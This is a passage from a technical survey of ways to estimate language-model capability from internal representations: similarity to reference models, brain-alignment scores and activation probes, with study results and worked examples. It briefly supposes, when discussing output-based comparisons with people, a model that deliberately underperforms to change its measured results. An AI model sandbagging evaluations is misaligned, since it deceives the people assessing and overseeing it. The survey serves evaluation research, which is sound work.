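| Long, detailed, human-written (DOCCI) | MMLU | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 | 0.001 |
| The same, cut to a tenth of their length | MMLU | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 | 0.005 |
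| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia (WIT) | MMLU | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Short and machine-written (CC3M) | MMLU | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Long, detailed, human-written (DOCCI) | ARC Challenge | 0.73 | 0.44 to 0.88 | 0.0002 |

The shuffling correction did not change the correlations of 0.66 and 0.73. The overlap was not significantly related to GSM8K scores on the detailed captions, and it had no consistent positive relation to them on the other sets.

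Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions must be clean and informative for the relation to appear. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the shortened DOCCI captions gave a correlation nearly as high as the full ones. The intervals overlap widely, so the order of the caption sets is uncertain, but Koepke and colleagues also have evidence that the Wikipedia captions are a poor test. Captions that describe their images badly add noise to every comparison. With the Wikipedia captions, the RSA correlation between two language models from different families was only 0.75, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 between language models on longer, machine-written captions for the same images.

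This study and the one by Koepke and colleagues are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Herbst and colleagues calculated a single correlation across old and new models, including the weak BLOOMZ models. Such a correlation can be high even if the overlap hardly changes among the strongest models. Koepke and colleagues tested whether a line fitted to old models extends to new ones. Repeating that test with the DOCCI captions would be more informative than either existing result.

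With the detailed captions, using the overlap to predict benchmark scores reduces the typical error by about a quarter for MMLU and a third for ARC. With the Wikipedia captions, it reduces the error for MMLU by only 11 percent. None of these correlations is adjusted for model size or training loss, and both could plausibly explain much of the relation. A natural comparison would be how well the language models' loss on the captions predicts the same scores.

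The difference between benchmarks is the most interesting result for an evaluator interested in a specific skill. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC require factual knowledge of the world, which vision models may represent in a similar way, while GSM8K mainly tests calculation. They conclude that the overlap is not a universal proxy for capability. The difference may also arise because developers can raise mathematics scores a lot through later training, which may not change how a model represents descriptions of photographs.

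Even for matching images with text, a higher overlap doesn't always mean a more capable system. CLIP learned to place images and their captions at nearly the same point, so it can find the right caption for an image directly. DINOv2 and a separate text model can't do this without further training. Yet on DOCCI, CLIP's image and text representations had an overlap of 0.29, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 had overlaps above 0.3 with models trained only on text. Two vision models or two language models reached about 0.5.

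### Coarse and fine agreement between language models

Comparing language models with each other avoids the difference between images and text. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models, from the BERT generation to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They adapted RSA so that it could give more weight to pairs of sentences that are close together. The average correlation on web text was about 0.53 when every pair had equal weight, about 0.10 among the closest 0.5 percent of neighbors, and 0.31 when the neighborhoods contained 20 percent of the sentences.

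Some of this drop may come from the method, because small errors can easily change the order of distances that are nearly equal. But the measure doesn't necessarily show weaker local agreement. Wu and Khosla constructed a case in which two models agree perfectly within small groups of points but hardly at all about how the groups are arranged.

This result is compatible with the finding that only neighborhood agreement survives correction, because the two studies asked different questions. Wu and Khosla measured how strongly given pairs of language models agree at each scale, whereas Gröger and colleagues measured which kind of agreement with vision models increases as language models improve. Suppose that a weak and a strong language model both score 0.50 for agreement about all distances, but the weak one scores 0.10 for agreement about neighbors and the strong one 0.15. Agreement about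 all distances is higher for both models, but only agreement about neighbors distinguishes them. The studies also used different measures. Two models can have the same ten neighbors in a different order, which lowers a correlation of distances but not the overlap between neighbors.

Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement depends on by changing the sentences given to one of the two models. Swapping who did what to whom, such as turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president", barely changed the correlation. Adding or removing a negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18, and scrambling the words lowered it from 0.47 to 0.22.

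In another test, both models received the same lists of invented words, and the correlation was still 0.31. It was about 0.48 for real sentences with one invented word. A good part of the similarity between language models therefore doesn't depend on understanding a text, and representations can be very similar even if they ignore who advised whom. An evaluator could subtract the similarity on meaningless text as a baseline, but nobody has shown that the remainder tracks capability better.

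### Recovering internal geometry from behavior

If a model's answers reveal how it arranges its representations, an evaluator might not need the activations. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested whether answers reveal this arrangement in eight instruction-tuned models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million responses.

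In the forced-choice task, a model received a noun with 16 other nouns and picked the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, it named any five related words. Schiekiera and colleagues counted how often each model gave each response to each noun and used the counts as the noun's coordinates. If a model picks "fur" and "purr" for "cat", and "fur" and "bark" for "dog", the two nouns share one of two responses, and the cosine between their coordinates is 0.5. The researchers adjusted the counts for responses that are common across nouns, then used RSA to compare the resulting similarities with those between the model's activations for the same nouns.

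In the table, the average correlations with the activations depend on whether the activations came from ordinary sentences that contain the noun or from the instructions for the forced-choice task.

| Source of the similarities | Ordinary sentences | Task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Free association | 0.14 | About 0.2 |
| FastText (fixed word vectors) | 0.15 | About 0.21 |
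| Average of the other seven models | 0.57 | About 0.8 |

A model's forced choices therefore reveal part of its internal geometry. Its free associations reveal no more about that geometry than ready-made word vectors do, probably because the responses are spread across too many different words.

The other models' activations predicted the similarities between nouns much better than the model's own behavior did. Schiekiera and colleagues also tested whether adding behavior improved predictions for nouns that they had left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the average of the other models explained 56.9 percent of the variance. Adding both kinds of behavior raised this to 58.7 percent.

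Outsiders could therefore approximate some of a closed model's geometry by asking it enough questions, so some measures of geometry don't require access to the weights. But the models share most of their geometry for common nouns, so there is little in it that could distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Schiekiera and colleagues did not compare geometry with capability, and differences in ability may appear only in representations of more complex material.

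### When the model is stronger than its reference

A stronger model that has learned new distinctions must differ from the reference model somewhere, which lowers its similarity to the reference. Suppose the reference arranges photographs of dogs by coat color and a stronger model arranges them by breed. A photograph will often have different neighbors in the two models. A weaker model that arranges the photographs by background will also differ from the reference, and its neighbors could overlap with the reference's as much as the stronger model's do.

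Some evidence suggests that a weak reference limits what similarity can measure. When Gröger and colleagues compared language models with video models, the overlap rose with language ability only for the two larger video models. With the smaller ones, it stayed low however large the language model was. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap leveled off for all four sizes of DINOv2, so a larger reference of the same kind did not prevent the plateau in their study. They did not test what happens when the vision and language models improve together, so the limit could come from the reference, the captions or a real end to convergence.

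This difficulty would remain even if models were approaching a common endpoint, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, because the reference model is also still approaching it. Once a new model is closer to the endpoint than the reference is, further progress could reduce its similarity to the reference or leave it unchanged. Averaging several strong references would remove some of their individual quirks, but the average would still reflect what those references have learned.

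Comparing a new model with several references of known and increasing strength could help a little. If the new model shares no family or training data with the strongest reference, but still resembles it more than the weaker ones after the shuffling correction, it has probably learned the broad categories that strong models share. That might set a rough lower limit on its factual knowledge of the kind MMLU and ARC test, though it would not show how far the model exceeds the reference. A low similarity would be harder to interpret, because the new model could be weak, trained on unusual data, or far stronger than every reference.

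## Similarity to brain recordings

An evaluator can also compare a model's activations with human brain activity. People understand language and recognize objects, so a model whose activations resemble their brain activity may share some of those abilities. Researchers call this resemblance brain alignment, and they usually measure it by testing how well a model's activations predict brain recordings from people or monkeys who saw or heard the same material.

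### From activations to a brain score

Most studies fit an encoding model, which is a regression from a model's activations to brain recordings. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent brain-scanning studies, and 22 of them used this method. For a language model, it works as follows:

1. People read or listen to sentences while a scanner or electrodes record activity at many sites in the brain.
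2. The researcher gives the same sentences to the model and records the activations of one layer.
3. For each site, the researcher uses some of the sentences to fit a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that predicts the recorded response.
4. The researcher applies the same weights to the remaining sentences and correlates the predictions with the recordings.
5. The researcher divides this correlation by a noise ceiling, which estimates the highest correlation that any model could reach, and averages the results over sites and people.

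If *x* is the activation for a sentence and *y* is the response at one site, step 3 finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

Σ (*y* − *w*·*x* − *b*)² + α Σ *w*ᵢ².

The first sum runs over sentences and the second over weights. The second sum penalizes large weights, which keeps the regression from fitting noise. In one common dataset, the larger experiment has 384 sentences, while an activation of the language model GPT2-XL has 1,600 numbers. Without a penalty, the regression could reproduce every response used in the fitting and still predict new ones badly. The score is then

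brain score = *r*(predicted, recorded) / noise ceiling.

Researchers need the ceiling because recordings contain noise that no model can predict. They often estimate it by predicting one person's responses from other people's. If the ceiling is 0.32 and a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.16, the score is 0.5. Variance explained is the square of a correlation, so this model explains about a quarter of the predictable variance and less than 3 percent of the total.

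The main recording methods measure different things:

| Method | What it records |
|---|---|
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds, in small blocks of tissue called voxels |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp |
| MEG | Magnetic fields just outside the head |
| ECoG | Voltage at electrodes on the surface of the brain, usually in surgical patients |
| Implanted electrodes | Firing of single neurons or small groups, mostly in monkeys |

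The first three are non-invasive. ECoG requires surgery but has high resolution in both time and space, according to the review *Linguistics and human brain*.

### The founding studies

The method comes from research on vision. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, for example, an image classifier's activations predicted responses in macaque inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual region, with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88. The classifier's later layers predicted IT best, while its earlier layers were better at predicting V4, which processes images before IT does.

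Early studies also found that better classifiers fit the brain better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, cite earlier work in which ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the fit to IT responses. At that correlation, knowing a model's fit would reduce the typical error in predicting its accuracy by 61 percent. Even in that work, the relation was weaker among the best classifiers. Researchers now compare models on Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks them by how well they predict neural recordings.

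*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 43 language models. It used fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, ECoG recordings of people reading sentences word by word, and fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. GPT2-XL did best overall, scoring close to 100 percent of the ceiling on both reading datasets and 32 percent on the stories. But the ceilings were only 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories, compared with 0.82 for some recordings from monkey IT. Even a perfect score on the passages therefore means a raw correlation of about 0.32.

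Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is probably optimized for prediction too. However, this result is weak evidence for estimating capability. A correlation of 0.44 reduces the typical error of an estimate by only 10 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for 43 independent models runs from 0.16 to 0.65. An evaluator can also measure next-word prediction directly from a model's loss, without brain recordings.

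Brain scores did not correlate with performance on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Schrimpf and colleagues trained only a linear readout for these tasks, so the GLUE scores may understate what the models could do. Even the link with next-word prediction is uncertain, since *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that perplexity, a measure of prediction error, predicted brain score poorly.

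### Brain alignment during training

If brain alignment tracked capability, it should keep rising as a model learns. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Language to Cognition*, using 34 checkpoints from each of eight Pythia models and five sets of brain recordings. They studied the brain's language network, a group of mostly left-sided regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of invented words. They selected units in each model by the same criterion, taking an equal number from each so that larger models would not have an advantage.

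Brain alignment stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million word pieces of training, rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion and then stayed flat up to 300 billion. Models of very different sizes followed a similar trajectory. It also resembles Pythia-1B's progress on the grammar test in *Crosscoding Through Time*.

AlKhamissi and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules of a language, from functional competence, which includes world knowledge and reasoning. Brain alignment was more closely related to formal competence than to functional competence, which kept improving after brain alignment had stopped rising. The relation between brain alignment and next-word prediction faded after about 2 billion word pieces of training.

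SmolLM2-360M, a small model from another family that was trained for much longer, showed a similar pattern. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion word pieces of training text, its score on HellaSwag rose from 0.47 to 0.56, its average score on grammar tests stayed near 0.80, and its brain alignment fluctuated between 0.47 and 0.54. A brain score could therefore help an evaluator recognize a model that has barely learned grammar, but it would not reflect most of what a model learns later.

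*Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) links this rise to the geometry of activations. The researchers measured curvature, the average angle by which the path of activations turns from word to word within a sentence. As Pythia-1B trained, curvature fell and alignment rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in most language regions. Because both changed steadily during training, the researchers also controlled for training time and for differences between layers. Lower curvature still went with higher alignment, and this relationship was statistically significant in four of six comparisons for the largest model but in at most one for each smaller model.

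They also measured the entropy of each sentence's spectrum, whose exponential is an effective rank. Over training, entropy's correlation with alignment was about −0.6, but it became positive after the same controls. As with other uses of effective rank, an evaluator would not know whether a higher value is better.

### Brain alignment and model size

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories to compare models from the Qwen, LLaMA and DeepSeek families with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights. The Qwen model with 3 billion weights had the same average brain score as the one with 14 billion, and a score 0.073 higher than the one with 1.5 billion (p = 0.004). The pattern was similar in the other two families and in recordings of the same people reading.

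The models saw at most 20 preceding words of a story at a time, which may hide some of the advantage of larger models, such as a better ability to follow a long argument. Still, when Oota and colleagues compressed the models, alignment and measured ability also changed by different amounts. Removing half of the weights from the 3-billion-weight Qwen model lowered its brain score only from 0.924 to 0.907. Storing weights at lower precision often reduced performance on tests of syntax, word forms and the structure of longer texts, but left alignment almost unchanged. Models of about 1 billion weights instead kept much of their performance on the linguistic tests but had clearly lower alignment.

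Other studies have found that alignment keeps rising with size. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Antonello and colleagues in which brain prediction improved with the logarithm of model size. But larger models also have wider activations, which give the regression more inputs. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every Pythia model, average alignment declined between 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights.

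### Visual cortex

Vision models show the same leveling off in a much larger sample. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 models on eight datasets, including fMRI, EEG and MEG from people and recordings from electrodes in monkeys. They fitted the curve

*S* = *E* − *A*(*X* + 10^λ)^(−α),

where *S* is the brain score and *X* is the compute, number of training images or number of weights. *E* is the level at which the score stops rising, and *A*, λ and α determine how it gets there. Suppose that *E* is 0.5, that α is 0.3 and that *X* is large enough for 10^λ to be negligible. Each tenfold increase in *X* then halves the remaining distance to the limit. A score might rise from 0.30 to 0.40, then to 0.45, then to 0.475. By that point, noise in the recordings could easily change the order of two models.

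Scores leveled off for every type of recording, and models trained with very different amounts of compute converged to similar values. The amount of brain data used to fit the regression affected the scores more than the models' initial training did. An evaluator therefore can't compare scores from two studies unless both used similar amounts of brain data.

Linsley and colleagues compared 135 image networks with new electrode recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys and found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict the recordings less well. A network with 74.3 percent accuracy predicted them as well as one with 84.9 percent. The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, shown at many positions, and came from regions selected for their response to faces. However, data from the Brain-Score platform showed the same decline on three other datasets.

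The cause seems to be the networks' training rather than accuracy itself. Accurate networks often relied on the background of a photograph, while the neurons responded mainly to faces, objects and cues associated with faces. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to classify images while also relying on the parts that people find important. These networks predicted the recordings better than any of the others without losing accuracy. Developers can therefore change a model's brain score a lot without changing its accuracy. Differences in brain score between models may reflect training choices more than ability.

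### Simple features that predict brain activity

Even a high brain score may have little to do with language. fMRI signals change slowly, so responses to neighboring sentences resemble each other whatever the sentences are about. If a researcher fits the regression on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and tests it on the third, the regression can predict the third response just from which passage the sentence comes from.

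Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* how large this effect is in the passage-reading dataset that Schrimpf and colleagues used. They replaced the language model with features that encode only which passage a sentence comes from and how close it is to other sentences in that passage. When sentences were shuffled between fitting and testing, as in the earlier work, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. The features accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 percent in the other.

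Researchers can fix this by keeping whole passages out of the data used for fitting. When Feghhi and colleagues did so, the layers of GPT2-XL that had scored best tended to score worst, and the correlations between the old and new layer scores were −0.93 and −0.76. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept out whole topics, which roughly halved the raw scores of trained models.

Untrained models raise a second problem. They have random weights and no language skills, yet untrained GPT2-XL had an average score of about 51 percent in the study by Schrimpf and colleagues. Models' untrained scores also correlated with their trained scores at 0.74. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the architecture itself might be brain-like.

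Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the passage-reading data. A sentence's length and its position in the passage together predicted brain activity better than any combination of features that included untrained GPT2-XL. An untrained model can encode both. It adds a position code to every word piece, and one of its operations gives each piece's activation a positive average, so summing the activations in a sentence gives larger totals for longer sentences.

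The question remains open for other recordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics and used the last token instead of a sum, but untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. They attribute this to how the architecture combines information across words. But adding fixed position codes raised the scores, so position may be part of the explanation here too.

Similar objections apply to trained models. Sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors explained most of trained GPT2-XL's score in the passage-reading data. Word senses and sentence structure explained a little more. Fixed word vectors can't answer a question or follow an instruction, so an evaluator can't infer those abilities from a score that they nearly reproduce.

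The width of the activations also matters. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) compared trained models with untrained copies of the same size. The untrained models predicted most of the human data better as they got larger. On the fMRI data, the added contribution of training shrank towards zero as the models grew. Width alone is not enough for a high score, since Schrimpf and colleagues found that random word vectors as wide as GPT2-XL's activations scored below 15 percent on average. But if an untrained network's score improves with size, an evaluator can't attribute the same improvement in trained models to greater ability.

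*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) applied stricter controls to three other datasets. To pass, a result had to improve on a baseline of nuisance features and beat a matched control. Only 67 of 432 results passed, all from electrodes inside the skull and none from MEG. The average improvement over the baseline per participant was −0.027, 0.008 and −0.014 in the three datasets, none distinguishable from zero.

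### What happens when researchers reduce brain alignment

Despite these criticisms, brain alignment may not be entirely an artifact. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that training raised alignment with the language network but not with V1, an early visual region, as one would expect if models learned something specific to language. López-Cardona and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva in which some alignment remained after controls for individual words and next-word prediction. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) concludes that there is at least some correspondence between model and brain representations.

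A stronger reply would show that a model needs brain-like representations to use language well. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to test this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* by directly reducing the brain alignment of BERT, GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 1 billion weights. They used fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of stories.

Merlin and Toneva added a small component to each model that learned to predict the recordings from the model's activations. Training would normally adjust the model to help this component, but they reversed the sign of the adjustment, so the model learned activations from which the recordings were harder to predict. At the same time, they trained the model on ordinary text prediction to preserve its language ability. For comparison, they trained a second model in the same way but shuffled the brain images so they no longer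 matched the text.

They then compared the two models on more than 200 linguistic tests. For BERT and LLaMA, the model with reduced alignment did significantly worse overall. For GPT-2, the result for *Harry Potter* narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and the results for the other stories were inconsistent because the training had reduced alignment less. When Merlin and Toneva averaged over all models and recordings, the overall drop was significant, but the drops in individual areas such as syntax, meaning and reasoning were not.

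The experiment shows that making a model less predictive of brain activity can damage its linguistic representations, but it does not isolate brain alignment as the cause. Brain responses depend partly on the grammar and meaning of what a person reads, so information about grammar helps to predict them. Training a model to remove whatever predicts the recordings will tend to remove that information, and tests of grammar will then find less of it. Training the model to remove information about each sentence's grammatical structure could have the same effect without any brain data.

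The shuffled images do not rule this out. They control for the extra training and the reversed adjustment, but they have no consistent relation to the text, so the model has little to remove. A better control would be a non-brain signal that has similar linguistic content and is as easy to predict from the activations as the recordings are. If removing that signal did less damage, the case for brain alignment would be much stronger.

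The linguistic tests also may not measure how well a model uses language. They use probes to check whether information such as a word's grammatical role is easy to read from a model's activations. Merlin and Toneva included only pairs of models that did not differ significantly in text prediction, so the model with reduced alignment could predict text about as well as its counterpart, at least on those stories. It may have stored the linguistic information in a form that the probes could not read, without losing much of its ability to use language.

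Merlin and Toneva also trained models to increase their brain alignment. These models did better on the linguistic tests than the comparison models in every setting, but the comparison models had gone through the reversed training, which may have harmed them. Compared with the original models, the brain-trained ones did better in most settings but worse in some. Brain recordings may well be useful training data, but that would not make a brain score a good way to rank models trained without such recordings.

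### Skills beyond the human reference

To tell whether a model can do mathematics or break into a computer, an evaluator needs a reference that represents those skills, and the language network probably doesn't. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), tasks that involve using numbers, understanding actions or thinking about other people's beliefs do not activate it. AlKhamissi and colleagues also cite patients who lost much of their language after damage to their language regions but could still calculate and reason.

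Other brain regions might be more informative. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect alignment with the multiple demand network, which is involved in logical reasoning, to track functional competence more closely. But suitable recordings are lacking. The passages in public datasets do not reliably engage this network, and most studies of it report one average for hard problems and another for easy ones, whereas an encoding model needs a separate response to each problem.

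Even with better recordings, the regression would ignore any part of an activation that doesn't help predict brain activity. Suppose two models represent everyday stories equally well, but only one can also solve differential equations. If people in the scanner listen to stories, the features that represent equations don't improve the predictions, so the two models get about the same score. A high score suggests that a model has some of the information reflected in the recordings, but it doesn't measure what else the model can do.

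A model may even score lower on brain similarity because it is better than people at a task, just as a model that is stronger than its reference model can seem less similar to that reference. This may already be happening with next-word prediction. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that language models have surpassed people at it, and in their larger models, brain alignment and the match to human reading times moved in opposite directions late in training.

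Some comparisons with people keep improving as models grow, at least over a limited range. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared how models and people complete sentences. The average squared distance in meaning between their answers fell from about 0.34 for a model with 70 million weights to 0.30 for one with 2.8 billion. But this measure compares outputs, which a deliberately underperforming model can change, and its best possible result is still a perfect match with people.

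Researchers could extend the human reference by recording the brain activity of experts, such as mathematicians working through many problems. This might eventually help measure rare human skills, but nobody can make such recordings for a skill that no person has.

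## Probes that read capability from activations

Dimension counts and similarity scores summarize a whole set of activations, most of which may be unrelated to the skill being evaluated. To isolate the relevant part, researchers train a probe on activations paired with labels, such as whether the model answered each question correctly. The probe learns the pattern that best predicts those labels. This method requires labeled data, but no reference model or brain recordings.

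### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose a layer computes only two numbers per question, and training has produced *w* = (1, −0.5) and *b* = −1. A question with the activation (3, 2) gives a sum of 1 and a predicted 73 percent chance of a correct answer. A question with the activation (1, 4) gives a sum of −2 and a 12 percent chance.

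To build such a probe, researchers:

1. give the model a large set of questions, grade its answers and label each question 1 (right) or 0 (wrong);
2. record the activation for each question at one layer, often at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything;
3. use part of the questions to find the *w* and *b* that make the labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights;
4. repeat this for other layers and penalties, and keep the version that does best on a second part of the questions;
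5. test that version once on the remaining questions.

The model's own weights do not change. Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can find more complicated patterns.

The labels determine what the probe measures. A probe trained on labels for whether statements are true tests whether the activations contain that knowledge, while one trained on labels for whether the model answered correctly predicts whether the model will answer new questions correctly. Averaging the second probe's predictions over a benchmark's questions estimates the score of a model or training checkpoint.

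### Good rankings and wrong scores

Most studies report a probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the probe gave the first a higher probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this invented example, two probes predict the results of four questions:

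| Question | Model's answer | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Right | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each probe ranks the right answer above the wrong one in three of the four possible pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But the average prediction is 65 percent for probe A and 32.5 percent for probe B, while the model's real score is 50 percent. A probe that predicted 50 percent for every question would get the score exactly right but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

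To estimate a score, a probe has to be calibrated. For example, about 70 percent of the answers it rates at 0.7 should be right. *What Am I Missing?* (2026), which studies models that ask a teacher for help, found its probe reasonably calibrated. Researchers can calibrate a probe by adjusting its predictions on one set of questions, but the adjustment may not hold for harder questions or a later version of the model.

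### Knowledge missing from the answers

A model may answer wrongly even when it has the information it needed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) asked models to find the step at which a group of AI agents had gone wrong. Qwen 7B found it in 13 percent of one set of cases and in none of another. The model may have been unable to find the step, or its activations may have identified it without affecting the answer. A linear probe can help distinguish these explanations.

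*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared probes with answers in 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. The models judged claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and probes judged the same claims from the models' activations. The researchers set the thresholds so that answers and probes accepted equal shares of the claims. For an average pair of models, both answers accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims, while both probes accepted 9.1 percent. The whole improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy.

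This suggests that activations contain some knowledge that does not appear in the answers. But the probes were trained on labeled claims, while only a threshold was adjusted for the answers. A fairer test would fine-tune each model on the same labels. If the fine-tuned models' answers then matched the probes, that would also show that the models can use the information, which a probe alone cannot show.

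### Predicting success before the model answers

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations recorded before the model generated any text. The table shows their math results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. The model answered each problem five times, and the most common answer counted as its final answer. The baseline in the last column uses only the words in the problem.

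| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe | AUROC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe did better than the words alone at every level, but it got worse as the model reasoned for longer. This may be because success then depends more on the reasoning itself, which the activation at the end of the prompt cannot fully reflect.

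The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because each AUROC is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of those, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked the two failures. On a larger test of 2,975 competition problems, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates also fell, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort.

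The same activations were much better at predicting how hard the competition problems were for school students, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Probes trained on the model's own results still identified its failures better than the students' results did, so these probes measured more than general difficulty.

Simple baselines sometimes performed nearly as well as the probes, or better. On programming problems, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the best word-based predictor had 0.86. For one small Qwen model that gave a single answer to each mathematics problem, problem length had a higher AUROC (0.73) than the linear probe (0.68).

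Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to send each problem to a cheap model that was likely to solve it. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort at about 70 percent lower cost. The result is useful for choosing a model for each problem, but an evaluator needs to know what one model can do.

A probe's errors also matter more to an evaluator on some questions than on others. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe to predict, from a model's reasoning, whether its final answer would be correct. The probe wrongly predicted success more often for failures classified as capability gaps, where the model seemed to lack the ability altogether, than for near misses.

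### Predicting the score of a checkpoint

Developers want to know how a model's skills change during training, but generating and grading thousands of answers at every checkpoint is slow. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried to replace this step with probes on checkpoints of OLMo3-7B, an open model. They sampled eight answers to each training question and trained the probes to predict the share that were correct. The table shows the average AUROC over six benchmarks at step 800,000, where a question counts as solved if at least half of its sampled answers were correct.

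| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model's loss on the question | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.58 |
| Probe made of small additions to the model's weights | 0.68 |
| Small transformer that receives activations from every layer | 0.79 |

The small transformer also worked on later checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues trained it at step 200,000, it had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one. The probe made of additions to the weights fell from 0.67 to 0.57 between the same checkpoints, presumably because training kept changing the weights it had adapted to.

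Evaluating a checkpoint took about 3 minutes with the probe and 47 minutes with generated answers. Preparing the probe took another 8.4 hours, mostly to generate the training labels, so the method starts to save time at about the twelfth checkpoint. For models that write long chains of reasoning, each evaluation was 232 times as fast with the probe as with generated answers.

These results do not yet show that the probe can track a rising score. If a model improved from 40 to 50 percent and the same questions remained the hardest, a probe that kept making its old predictions would have much the same AUROC at both checkpoints but miss the improvement. The small transformer also has access to the question itself, because it receives the first layer's representation of every word piece. It may therefore have learned which questions are hard for models of this kind. A baseline trained only on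 the text of the questions would show how much of the 0.79 comes from that.

The comparison with loss is also narrow. Liu and colleagues used the model's loss on the question, which mostly measures how predictable the question's wording is. They did not compare the probe with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, or with a curve that forecasts a benchmark score from average loss.

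One of their tests does compare estimated scores directly. On HumanEval, the probe's estimate was off by 2.6 percentage points, while an estimate from a 2 percent sample of the problems was off by 23 points. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that sample contains about three, and almost any method should beat an estimate based on so few.

### Choosing questions and finding weak skills

Researchers can also use activations to shorten benchmarks. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced RepCore, which selects a few questions to represent a whole benchmark. They ran ten models on all the questions and trained a network to convert each model's last activation into a list of 32 numbers that predicts whether its answer was correct. They averaged these lists across the models, grouped questions with similar averages and picked one question from each group. A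 new model answers only the selected questions, and a simple regression estimates its full score.

The table compares RepCore with random question selection on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions. It shows the rank correlation between estimated and full scores, and the average error in percentage points.

| Questions asked | Random: correlation | Random: error | RepCore: correlation | RepCore: error |
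|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 8.7 | 0.76 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 6.0 | 0.87 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 3.7 | 0.94 | 3.2 |

RepCore's advantage shrinks quickly and is only half a point with 50 questions. In some comparisons, a method that uses only whether answers were right or wrong had a slightly lower error. RepCore never reads the new model's activations, so it can be used on closed models, but its estimate depends entirely on how the new model answers the selected questions.

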